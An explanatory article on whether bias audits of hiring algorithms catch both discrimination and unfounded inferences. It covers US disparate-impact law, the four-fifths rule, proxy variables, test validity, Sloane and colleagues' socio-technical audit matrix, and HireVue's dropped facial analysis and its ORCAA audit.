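# Whether audits of hiring algorithms cover discrimination and unfounded inference

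## What a hiring audit measures and what it can miss

Hiring tools are programs that score, rank, filter or recommend job applicants. Employers use them on CVs, questionnaires, games and recorded interviews, mostly to save time and money, and vendors tend to promise fairness as well. A bias audit checks that promise by comparing the tool's results for different groups of applicants, such as men and women, and reporting how much they differ. Some laws now require employers to obtain an audit. It can show that a tool advances women less often than men, but not whether the score measures what the vendor claims. Much of the argument about hiring audits concerns this limitation.

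### Where the software acts

The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), and employers now use software at every stage of narrowing them down. During sourcing, when employers gather candidates, programs select who sees a job advertisement and rank people's profiles against vacancies. During screening, when employers reduce the pool, tools extract skills and experience from CVs, score questionnaires, ask basic questions through a chatbot, or estimate traits from how candidates play short games. Some game-based tools instead look for candidates whose play resembles that of current employees.

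In an asynchronous video interview, the candidate answers set questions alone in front of a camera, and a model infers personality or "hireability" from facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice. At selection, when the employer chooses among the finalists, programs search criminal records and social media and estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary. Data on past hires is then used at the start of the process, where sourcing and screening tools commonly predict outcomes such as how long a candidate would stay in the job.

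An audit usually covers one tool at one of these stages, and small gaps multiply. Suppose women advance at 90% of the men's rate in each of three rounds. Each round meets the usual 80% threshold, but across all three women advance at only 73% of the men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which falls below it. The figures also leave out people whom the advertising software never reached. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, call this the "thin slice" problem and show that it is older than the software. Of more than 100 field experiments on racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Most stopped at the invitation to interview, though much further discrimination took place after it.

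### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment is intentionally rejecting someone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, the categories that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects. (Other statutes cover age and disability.) An employer who had a program deduct points for being a woman would commit it. Disparate impact, which requires no intent, occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately excludes one group and the employer cannot justify the practice. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, as JURIST recounts in *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

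The U.S. Supreme Court set out the three steps of a disparate-impact case in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. First, the applicant has to show adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. The employer may then defend the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs. For example, if a physical agility test screened out most women, the employer would have to show that the test was related to the work, and would still lose if it refused to adopt another available test that predicted performance as well and excluded fewer women.

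A bias audit deals with the first of these steps. So does *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on AI hiring tools from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The guidance expressly does not address whether a tool is a valid measure of job-related traits. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, an employer who shows that a practice does not cause the disparity need not show that the practice is necessary for the business. In a disparate-impact case, therefore, the soundness of the tool comes up only once there is a disparity to explain.

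The same section forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, so an employer can't respond to a bad result by, for example, adding five points to every woman's score. The employer can instead change the tool during development or choose another. The EEOC pointed out that software makes this easier, because development often produces several versions that work about equally well. It warned that an employer who passes over the less discriminatory version may be liable.

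An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and on June 9, 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution, on the ground that they press employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion's narrower reading, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice directly caused the disparity and name an equally effective alternative. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that disparate-impact doctrine is expressly written into the statute and that such opinions bind no one outside the executive branch, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The opinion does not amend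 Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The looser defence probably matters most for hiring tools, since the employer's justification is the main point at which this body of law addresses whether a score relates to the job.

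### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A bias audit starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

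Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is in the EEOC's *§ 1607.4* (1978), part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The tool in the example barely passes, since with 39 women instead of 40 its ratio would be 0.78.

The four-fifths rule is a screening heuristic, "not intended as a legal definition", according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines, which also illustrates how the rule can mislead in both directions. If a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants, the selection rates are 90% and 96%. Their ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. Yet the ban rejects Hispanic applicants at two and a half times the rate of non-Hispanic white applicants, and with figures from a large national sample the agencies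 would treat that as adverse impact. If an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, which is below the threshold, but four hires are too few to support any finding.

Courts often look at statistical significance instead, which takes the size of the pool into account. In the example with 50 men and 40 women, the gap of ten percentage points is about 1.4 standard errors (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would still occur by luck about one time in six. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, the ratio is again 0.8, but the gap is 4.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to occur by luck.

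### Why deleting the race column is not enough

Many vendors remove race and sex from the data before their software processes it. This guards against the crudest disparate treatment but does little about proxies, which are features that can stand in for a protected category because they correlate with it. Names and languages on a CV can indicate a migration background, as Fabris and colleagues observe, and the timbre of a voice in a video can indicate gender.

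In a hypothetical case, 200 people apply for a job in a segregated city with two postcodes, A and B. Half are Black and half are white. The employer deletes the race column from its data but keeps the postcode. The hiring tool was trained on past hiring records that favoured people from postcode B, so it advances 60% of applicants from B and 30% from A.

| | Postcode A | Postcode B | Total advanced |
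|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 24 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 36 of 100 |
| White applicants | 6 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 54 of 100 |

Within each postcode, the tool treats Black and white applicants identically, but its overall impact ratio is still 36 / 54, or 0.67. Although the race column was deleted, guessing race from postcode would be right for 160 of the 200 applicants. Amazon had a similar problem with a CV-screening tool, since retired, that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to show how ordinary-looking details can encode a protected category.

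A bias audit would flag the postcode tool, although the impact ratio alone would not identify the postcode as the cause. An audit can miss other proxies. For example, a tool might deduct points for attending a women's college and add points for an unrelated feature that is more common among women. The two effects may cancel and leave an impact ratio of 1, even though graduates of women's colleges still lose points for something tied to their sex.

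### Reliability, validity and a tool that scores at random

A tool with no proxies may still be worthless. Psychological testing provides two terms for describing this problem, reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of a score. If a candidate gives the same interview twice and gets 80 and then 35, the score is unreliable. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of a trait or a predictor of job performance.

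Construct validity is evidence that a test score tracks the construct it is supposed to measure, an unobserved quality such as conscientiousness. For hiring, the EEOC guidelines also require that the quality be important to success in the job. Criterion validity is evidence that scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of job performance.

Reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.25 cannot correlate with job performance above 0.5. A highly reliable score can still be invalid. A tape measure gives the same height every time, but height is not a measure of conscientiousness. Criterion validity also depends on the quality of the criterion. If managers' ratings are biased, a tool can predict the ratings well and reproduce the bias. *Auditing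 employment algorithms for discrimination*, published by Brookings, raises this risk for models trained on performance reviews and salaries.

Suppose a hiring tool gives each applicant a random number and advances the top half. With a large pool, it would pass a bias audit even though its scores have no reliability or validity and give the employer no information about the applicants. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, about 500 of each would advance, so the impact ratio would be close to 1 and would fall below 0.8 less than once in a million runs. The tool might fail with a small pool. With 20 men and 20 women, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about one time in three. Federal guidelines wouldn't require evidence that the tool works either, as the EEOC explained: "If there is no adverse impact, there is no validation requirement".

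Choosing applicants by lottery has no disparate impact on any group. But if a vendor sells the lottery as a measure of conscientiousness, the employer pays for nothing, and applicants lose jobs over a trait that nobody measured.

Adding randomness can also lift a tool above the threshold. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.7. If the vendor replaces half of its decisions, picked at random, with a lottery that advances 42.5% of everyone, the rates become 46.25% and 38.75%, and the ratio rises to 0.84. The tool now clears the threshold because the vendor made it worse at whatever it did. Conversely, a test that predicts performance well can have a low impact ratio, which is why the law gives employers a chance to justify a low ratio.

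### Who does the auditing

People use the word "audit" for very different exercises. Vecchione and colleagues explain that in the social sciences, an audit is a field experiment. In one design, called a correspondence study, researchers might send employers CVs that differ only in the name and count the replies. When applied to software, the word has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including field experiments, tables of selection rates, and readings of the source code.

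Who hires the auditor also matters. In an internal audit, the company examines its own tool and decides what to disclose. Amazon found the bias in its CV tool this way and did not disclose it, and the public learned of it years later from a Reuters reporter. In a vendor-paid audit, an outside firm usually has better access than an auditor without a contract could get, but it depends on the vendor for its fee and perhaps for its next job. Independent auditors, who can be academics, journalists or regulators, have no such stake in the result, but without the vendor's cooperation they may have to test the product from outside.

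The distinction between the last two is not clear. Brookings considers it acceptable for the vendor to pay the auditor if the payment comes before the results, the auditor has no other financial tie to the vendor and controls what it publishes, and the vendor lets the auditor examine its data, code or models directly. Financial auditors work under professional standards and face lawsuits when they approve false accounts. Brookings found no equivalent for audits of hiring algorithms, so vendors and auditors could decide between themselves how thorough an audit would be.

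In 2022 the researchers Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and Rumman Chowdhury argued that auditing standards fail to address tools that treat group membership as a fixed essence and infer people's character or ability from their looks or behaviour without sound evidence of a link. Whether this criticism applies to a given audit depends partly on whether the audit detects proxies for group membership. It also depends on how the auditor assigns applicants to groups, since an impact ratio requires a label for every applicant and few CVs state a race. Finally, it depends on whether anyone checks that the tool's inferences are sound, rather than only that it advances each group at a similar rate.

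## A proposal to audit a tool's assumptions

In a short workshop paper, *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (2021), Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury proposed that auditors examine the claims behind a hiring tool as well as its results. They published a fuller version under the same title in the journal *Patterns* in 2022.

The proposal responds to the limited scope of existing audits. Developers often set an audit's limits in advance, and auditors have mostly compared a tool's performance across protected categories. Such an audit may find that a tool scores women's CVs too low, and the developer can then retrain it. But if the claim the tool is based on is false, retraining can't fix it, and nothing the auditor measures would reveal the problem.

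Their main example is an "emotion detection" system that rates a candidate's trustworthiness from a video interview. The vendor has to assume that facial expressions or pupil dilation reveal what a person feels, that those feelings reveal whether the person can be trusted, and that the resulting score predicts how they will perform at work. Sloane and colleagues report that such claims have largely failed to show scientific validity. Like a lottery, the tool could pass a bias audit without helping the employer identify honest candidates. The workshop paper calls such a system "fundamentally broken" even if it works as intended.

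*Hiring Algorithms Based on Junk Science May Cost You Your Dream Job* (Meyer, 2022) gives two reasons why employers may not notice that a tool is flawed and stop paying for it. First, feedback on a hire takes months or years, and the applicants whom the tool rejected never get a chance to prove it wrong. Second, managers welcome anything that leaves them fewer CVs to read, so a company that investigated its tool would risk losing a cheap and accepted way of rejecting applicants.

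### Bias that passes from one tool to the next

Employers usually run several tools in sequence, and the output of one becomes the input of the next. Sloane and colleagues describe a company that uses one tool to find people and encourage them to apply, and another to rank their CVs. The company audits the ranker for gendered language and corrects it. If the outreach tool favoured men, the pool of applicants will still have too few women.

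Suppose 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women would apply if invited. The outreach tool contacts 400 of the men and 200 of the women, and all of them apply. The corrected ranker advances a quarter of each group, or 100 men and 50 women, so its impact ratio is 1. But the women's ratio is 0.5 when calculated over everyone who would have applied if invited, because the ranker can't advance women who didn't apply.

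Sloane and colleagues conclude that assessors should consider each tool's place in the sequence when judging it. Their method does this only partly, because it assesses one tool at a time and records only the stage at which the tool operates. To calculate the 0.5 in the example, an assessor would need the outreach tool's data, which may belong to another vendor. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, instead follows the process from end to end, on the grounds that checks of single components show little of how tools and organisations interact. The sequence also includes people, and an unfair hiring manager can ignore the candidates a fair algorithm suggests, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in its summary of Vecchione and colleagues' work.

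### The seven elements of the matrix

Sloane and colleagues propose a form with seven entries, which they call a socio-technical matrix. The assessor starts with the name of the hiring tool and its funnel stage: sourcing, screening, interviewing or selection. The goal is what the employer wants from the tool, such as picking out the top 1% of applicants while keeping the pool diverse. The data entry covers what the developer used to train and test the tool and what applicants supply, which may include recordings of their faces and voices. The function is a plain description of how the tool works and what it optimises for.

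The last two entries are unusual. The assumption is the supposed link between the data and what the hiring manager wants to know. For example, a vendor whose tool compares new CVs with those of successful employees assumes that the attributes on those CVs predict success. The epistemological roots are the assumption's intellectual history and scholars' criticisms of it. To fill in this entry, the assessor has to do archival research, interview developers and hiring managers, and watch how they work. Sloane and colleagues therefore want psychologists, social scientists and historians of science on audit teams. In their account, existing audits may cover goal, data and function but generally leave out assumptions, roots and the effects of one tool on another.

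They filled in the matrix for four commercial products, all used in screening. In condensed form, the 2022 entries are as follows.

| | Hiretual | Codility | Pymetrics | Humantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Assess experience | Assess skill | Assess ability | Assess personality |
| Data | CVs, professional and social media profiles, a proprietary database | Coding exercises | Game scores of applicants and workers | CVs, LinkedIn and Twitter profiles |
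| Function | Match profiles to jobs | Screen people in or out by test results | Screen people in or out by game results | Match personality profiles to jobs |
| Assumption | Professional and social profiles can be matched to job fit | Coding test results predict job skills | Game results predict job success | Personality predicts job fit |
| Roots | Social network theory: your connections reveal your identity | Vocational aptitude testing: test scores predict ability | Eugenics: ability is innate and tests can reveal it | Personality types: personality is stable and predicts performance |

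The workshop paper listed Humantic's roots as physiognomy, the idea that a person's appearance reveals their personality. The journal article changed this to personality types, left the product's other entries as they were, and gave no reason for the change. The two lineages call for different tests. An auditor who suspected physiognomy would swap the candidate's photograph and see whether the score changed, while one who started from personality types would check whether the score was stable over time and predicted performance. The same three assessors gave two answers about one product within a year, which is a reliability problem in the sense psychologists apply to tests. They report no check of whether independent assessors would agree.

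They also worked from public information about the products and historical research on vendors' common claims, although their own instructions call for interviewing developers and users and inspecting data and models directly. The completed table is therefore best read as a demonstration. It contains no validation evidence from the vendors, and it would be unfair to treat "eugenics" as an audit finding about Pymetrics.

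The matrix's seven entries also leave out how a tool or an auditor decides an applicant's race or sex, even though the article's conclusion criticizes auditing standards for neglecting approaches that "essentialize membership in protected categories". The essentialism in the matrix concerns ability and personality, which vendors may treat as fixed inner properties of a person.

### Whether a bad ancestry makes a bad test

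The origin of an idea does not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation, which psychologists use to find out whether tests work. A game-based hiring tool also does not depend on the eugenicists' belief that ability is innate, because how people play a game could predict how they work even if they had learned every skill involved.

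Occupational psychologists also have extensive evidence that some tests predict performance. Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998) compared 19 ways of choosing employees and concluded that tests of general mental ability worked very well and that graphology, the analysis of handwriting, did not work at all. It estimated the correlation between ability and job performance at 0.51. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants is the better worker about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a choice made by coin toss.

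That estimate is now disputed. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that the raw correlations in the older studies were only about 0.2 to 0.3, and that statistical corrections roughly doubled them. The disputed correction is for range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will be similar, and the correlation with performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. Psychologists therefore adjust the figure upwards.

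Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that earlier reviewers adjusted far too much. The reviewers took the size of the adjustment from studies in which employers had generally used the test to choose among applicants, then applied it to every study. In about 80% of the studies, the people tested already held the job, and their employers had usually chosen them in some other way. Their scores probably varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would, so they needed little adjustment. Without that adjustment, and with some newer data, the estimates fall. The last column below converts the new figures in the same way as before.

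| Method | 1998 estimate | Re-estimate | Higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

These are averages, and results vary a good deal between workplaces. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of estimates runs from 0.18 to 0.66. More recent data suggest an even lower average for ability tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found 0.22.

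Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) object in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that missing information about range restriction does not show that there was none. They cite evidence that ability test scores typically vary only about 70% as much in the restricted group as among applicants. By the standard formula for direct selection on the test, correcting for this would raise 0.31 to about 0.42. Sackett, Berry and colleagues reply in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* with newer data on about 38,000 people who took a federal aptitude test. They estimate that applicants' scores varied only 6% more than employees' did, while the influential older analysis had estimated about 50%. Steel and Fariborzi (2024) lend them some support in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*. They find that the correction is now minimal in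 about three-quarters of cases, and suggest that employers who require degrees have already filtered applicants by ability.

Another objection is that most of these studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite US Army research in which ability correlated at only 0.15 with a factor drawn from ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. Sackett and colleagues accept that ability may matter more for training and technical tasks, and say they are not arguing for the demise of ability testing. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) defend using the tests in hiring in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. The dispute is over whether the correlation is nearer 0.2 or 0.5, and at either figure an ability test has some value despite its eugenic roots.

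The size of a test's validity still matters for discrimination law. Ability tests show an average gap of 0.79 standard deviations between Black and white test-takers, the largest of any method that Sackett and colleagues reviewed. If half of white applicants passed such a test, only about 21% of Black applicants would, an impact ratio of 0.43. The employer would then have to defend the test. Dropping the ability test from a set of six selection methods cuts the set's combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. This makes it much easier to find a comparable alternative that excludes fewer people.

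The evidence for personality tests is weaker but fairly consistent. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2022), a synthesis of 54 meta-analyses, puts the correlation between conscientiousness and job performance at 0.20. Sackett and colleagues' figures for the other four traits (extraversion, agreeableness, emotional stability and openness) lie between 0.06 and 0.11, or up to 0.23 when the questions are about behaviour at work. Vendors should also be careful about relying on results from people who had no job at stake, given the difference reported in *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025).

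None of this validates a program that guesses personality from a CV. Much of the research on traits used questionnaires, and a vendor who replaces the questionnaire has to show that the new score measures the same thing. Suppose a program's score correlates at 0.5 with conscientiousness, conscientiousness correlates at 0.2 with performance, and the score has no other connection to performance. The score then correlates with performance at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers is the better worker about 53% of the time. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for a body of validity evidence on game-based assessments and automated video interviews.

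### From history to a test of the tool

Sloane and colleagues would probably accept most of this. They do not say that a tool's lineage alone refutes it, and they allow that an audit may find a construct "sound and necessary" for a hiring decision. They think an auditor should use the history to decide which construct to question, and then test its validity. They warn against running the validity test alone, because an auditor who only checks whether a tool measures "trustworthiness" has already accepted that a camera could detect it. Ability testing is a fair example for them, because its history is a good reason to look closely at how the tests treat different races, and the gap between races is large.

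An auditor can test a tool's assumption by turning it into a prediction. If a vendor assumes that personality is stable, its tool should give the same person much the same score when only the file type of the CV changes. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), by a team that included Sloane, applied this idea to two commercial products. Unstable scores count against a tool, but stability alone does not show that the scores are meaningful. Some constructs can also change, although Sloane and colleagues suggest that constructs carry an implicit claim to stability. Emotions change within minutes, and a programmer who practises should get a better result on a coding test.

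Meyer reduces the proposal to two questions: what relationship the vendor assumes between the input data and job performance, and whether research supports it. This version is easier to apply and avoids the argument over whether the assumption descends from eugenics, because the auditor looks only for current evidence. However, the auditor loses the historian's help in recognizing an old, discredited idea in a new product.

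Either version needs an auditor who is free to conclude that the product should not exist. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company's own auditors have that freedom. They call the matrix a proposal and leave it to later researchers to apply it and test whether it reduces harm. The stability audit is the one clear later use of the matrix, and it is not an independent trial because Sloane took part in it.

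## HireVue and the analysis of faces in video interviews

HireVue, a Utah company, sold a product similar to the emotion detector that Sloane and colleagues use as their main example. It began with software for recording webcam interviews, and in 2014 it added a program that scored the recordings. By late 2019, more than 100 employers, including Hilton and Unilever, were using the program, and it had analysed over a million candidates (Harwell, *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, 2019). In January 2021 the company released an audit and announced on the same day that it had dropped facial analysis, but the dates show that the audit did not prompt that decision.

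### From a recording to a score

A standard assessment took about 30 minutes. The candidate answered half a dozen questions, and the software extracted up to 500,000 data points from the recording. These described the candidate's words, the sound of the voice, and "facial action units", which are small muscle movements such as furrowing the brow. Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief psychologist, told Harwell that these movements could make up 29% of a person's score.

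To train the model for a particular job, HireVue gave the same assessment to the employer's current workers, from the best to the worst. It matched their recordings with their performance, such as how well they met sales quotas. Candidates who looked and sounded like the better workers scored well. The software also rated candidates on qualities such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability", and sorted them into high, medium and low tiers. Employers could still consider the bottom tier, but several told Harwell that they mostly focused on the highest-ranked candidates. Candidates never saw their scores, and HireVue did not always know how the system had arrived at them.

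Hilton said its average hiring time fell from six weeks to five days with HireVue's software, and Unilever credited the software with saving about $1 million a year in recruiting costs. Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, argued that human recruiters reject people for their shoes or their looks and that an algorithm removes most of that bias.

Training on real performance data is a point in HireVue's favour, since it ties the score to something the employer cares about. But a model trained on very many inputs from few workers will find spurious patterns. If 10,000 features had nothing to do with sales, about 500 would still correlate with sales by chance at the usual 5% significance level. A vendor can catch this by testing the model on workers left out of the training data. In *Industry leadership*, HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), wrote that the company continuously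 validates and tests its models.

### What a facial movement means

Software can detect a facial movement correctly and still be wrong about its meaning. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who studies emotion, led a 2019 review of more than 1,000 papers on whether faces show universal expressions of emotion and how well algorithms can interpret them. According to Harwell, her team found that programs had become good at telling a smile from a frown, but were still imprecise about what either one means and poor at accounting for how culture and social setting shape expression. Barrett said that people scowl when they are angry, but also when they are concentrating, confused or have gas.

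Suppose that 5% of 1,000 candidates are angry during an interview, and that 30% of the angry candidates and 10% of the others scowl. Then 15 angry candidates and 95 others would scowl. A program that detected every scowl and labeled it as anger would be wrong about 95 of those 110 people. Even a correct label would only describe a candidate's mood during one interview, which is weak evidence of how they would cope with irritable customers year after year.

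HireVue had a reply that doesn't depend on emotions. Zuloaga said in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that facial movements correlated with job performance in some customer-facing roles, perhaps because smiling is useful there. A hotel that wants smiling receptionists could treat a smile in the interview as a small sample of the work, and Barrett's evidence does not count against that use. However, the argument covers only some jobs and does not support a rating of "personal stability". Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics, told SHRM that people can fake expressions and that nobody had independently validated facial analysis as a predictor of job success.

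### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue for deceptive and unfair practices. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleged that HireVue deceived candidates by assuring them that it did not use facial recognition "for identity recognition purposes". EPIC pointed out that the FTC's definition of facial recognition includes analysing a face to predict expression or emotion. HireVue may have meant only that it did not use faces to identify people, so this part of the dispute was largely about the meaning of "facial recognition".

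In its unfairness charge, EPIC alleged that HireVue had not ensured the accuracy, reliability or validity of its assessments and had shown no legitimate purpose for using secret, unproven algorithms to measure traits such as "emotional intelligence". A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. EPIC cited lost jobs and lost privacy as the injury.

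A complaint to the FTC avoids a limit of discrimination law, which considers whether a test is sound only after someone has shown a disparity between groups. The FTC can act against a company that lacks a "reasonable basis" for what it tells consumers, whether or not the product treats groups differently. EPIC used that rule only against HireVue's denial that it used facial recognition, although the claim to measure emotional intelligence looks like a better target. EPIC's page on the case, *In re HireVue*, lists no response from the FTC.

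### What ORCAA examined

When Harwell was reporting, HireVue declined to open its system to an independent audit but said it was looking into hiring an auditor. It chose O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020 and reported on it in *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020).

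The audit covered only one use of HireVue's ready-made assessments, the screening of students and other early-career candidates. These assessments used recorded answers and short games to score candidates in eight areas, including dependability, adaptability and cognitive ability. The employer interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest. ORCAA did not examine custom assessments, which predict an outcome that the client picks, such as sales. The models that Harwell described, trained on a client's own workers, appear to be of this type.

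ORCAA called the audit "an extended conversation". It read HireVue's documentation and spoke to HireVue's data scientists, psychologists and lawyers, a client, a fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neurodivergent candidates. It asked them how the assessment might fail and what that would mean for them. One of the groups, re:work, seems to be the Chicago charity of that name which, according to Harwell, used HireVue's assessments to choose its trainees. ORCAA arranged the concerns in a grid, picked out the most serious and worked through remedies with HireVue. Brookings points out that ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data independently or evaluate the models directly. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's assurances about which remedies were in place.

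The conversations did uncover something that a table of selection rates might have missed. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they seemed to contain too little to analyse, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. A main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue started scoring those answers by algorithm, and the gap in referrals to human scorers closed. ORCAA does not report what scores the candidates then received, so the change may have helped or hurt them.

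HireVue ran the bias tests itself. Its rule was to withhold any assessment that showed both a low impact ratio and a statistically significant gap by race, ethnicity, gender or age. If the evidence was mixed, it advised clients not to reject anyone based on the score.

To remove proxies, HireVue checked how strongly each variable correlated with race, gender and age, and left out those that correlated strongly and predicted little. A strong proxy could therefore stay if it also predicted well. Checking variables one at a time can also miss proxies that are weak alone but strong together. Suppose 21 speech habits, independent of one another, each occur in 60% of women and 40% of men. In a pool with equal numbers of each, any one habit has a correlation of only 0.2 with sex, and using it to guess a candidate's sex would give the right answer 60% of the time. Guessing that candidates with most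 of the 21 habits are women and the rest are men would give the right answer about 83% of the time.

ORCAA considered validity only "as it relates to fairness and bias concerns". It asked whether the models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, and reported that they do, but gave no figure. This suggests that the software can stand in for a reviewer, but doesn't show that the reviewers are right. If reviewers tend to rate smiling candidates as more dependable, a model that copies them would pass this test. Suppose the software's scores correlate at 0.7 with reviewers' ratings, and the ratings correlate with job performance at 0.42, the recent estimate for structured interviews. If the software has no other connection to performance, its scores would correlate with performance at about 0.29.

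HireVue's press release (2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and described the audited assessment as "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". HireVue may have meant that it had built this assessment by its usual method, but a client could easily have thought the result covered the whole business. Brookings concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, and criticised it for requiring readers of the report to accept a non-disclosure agreement. However, no law required HireVue to commission an audit, and few vendors had done so.

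### Why HireVue stopped analysing faces

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020, according to SHRM, the month before ORCAA started its audit. The audit therefore can't have prompted the decision, which HireVue also presents as independent of it. The change applied to new assessments, and HireVue removed facial analysis from older ones as each came up for annual review. In December 2020, ORCAA described that process as still under way.

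ORCAA's report discusses the visual features in terms of accessibility, and the concerns it describes don't address whether a face predicts anything about a worker. Stakeholders worried that face analysis would make candidates uncomfortable, and that the software would send people with head or face coverings to human review more often.

The company said it dropped facial analysis because software had become much better at analysing language, so visual data no longer added much. Zuloaga said in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for roles with a lot of customer contact.

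Mondragon's 29% is a share of the score, while this figure is a contribution to accuracy, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Zuloaga also told SHRM that people's words and faces often "align closely", which means that much of the facial data repeated what the words already showed.

Suppose a language score correlates with performance at 0.40, a face score at 0.30, and the two scores with each other at 0.75. The face score then adds no information about performance beyond what the language score contains (0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30). A total score that gives the face score 29% of the weight correlates with performance at 0.39, slightly less than the language score alone. But the face score could still decide an individual's result. A candidate with an average language score and a face score two standard deviations below the mean, perhaps because their face moves little, would drop from the middle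 of the ranking to about the 27th percentile.

Public outcry also influenced the decision, as Kevin Parker, the chief executive, acknowledged in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). He said customers got some benefit from facial analysis, but "it wasn't worth the concern". The outcry gave HireVue a reason to drop the feature, and the company's own results probably explain why it lost little by doing so. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, was surprised because HireVue had used facial analysis to market the product. The company never said that faces reveal nothing about character, so another vendor could read its results as a reason to build a better face model.

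### Scoring the words instead

Parker told SHRM that the software now mainly transcribed candidates' answers and assessed their content, not their accent or diction. Pauses and tone of voice were still small factors in early 2021, and HireVue was checking them for bias. If Zuloaga's "nonverbal data" included the voice, the 0.25% figure was as good a reason to stop analyzing pauses and tone as to stop analyzing faces.

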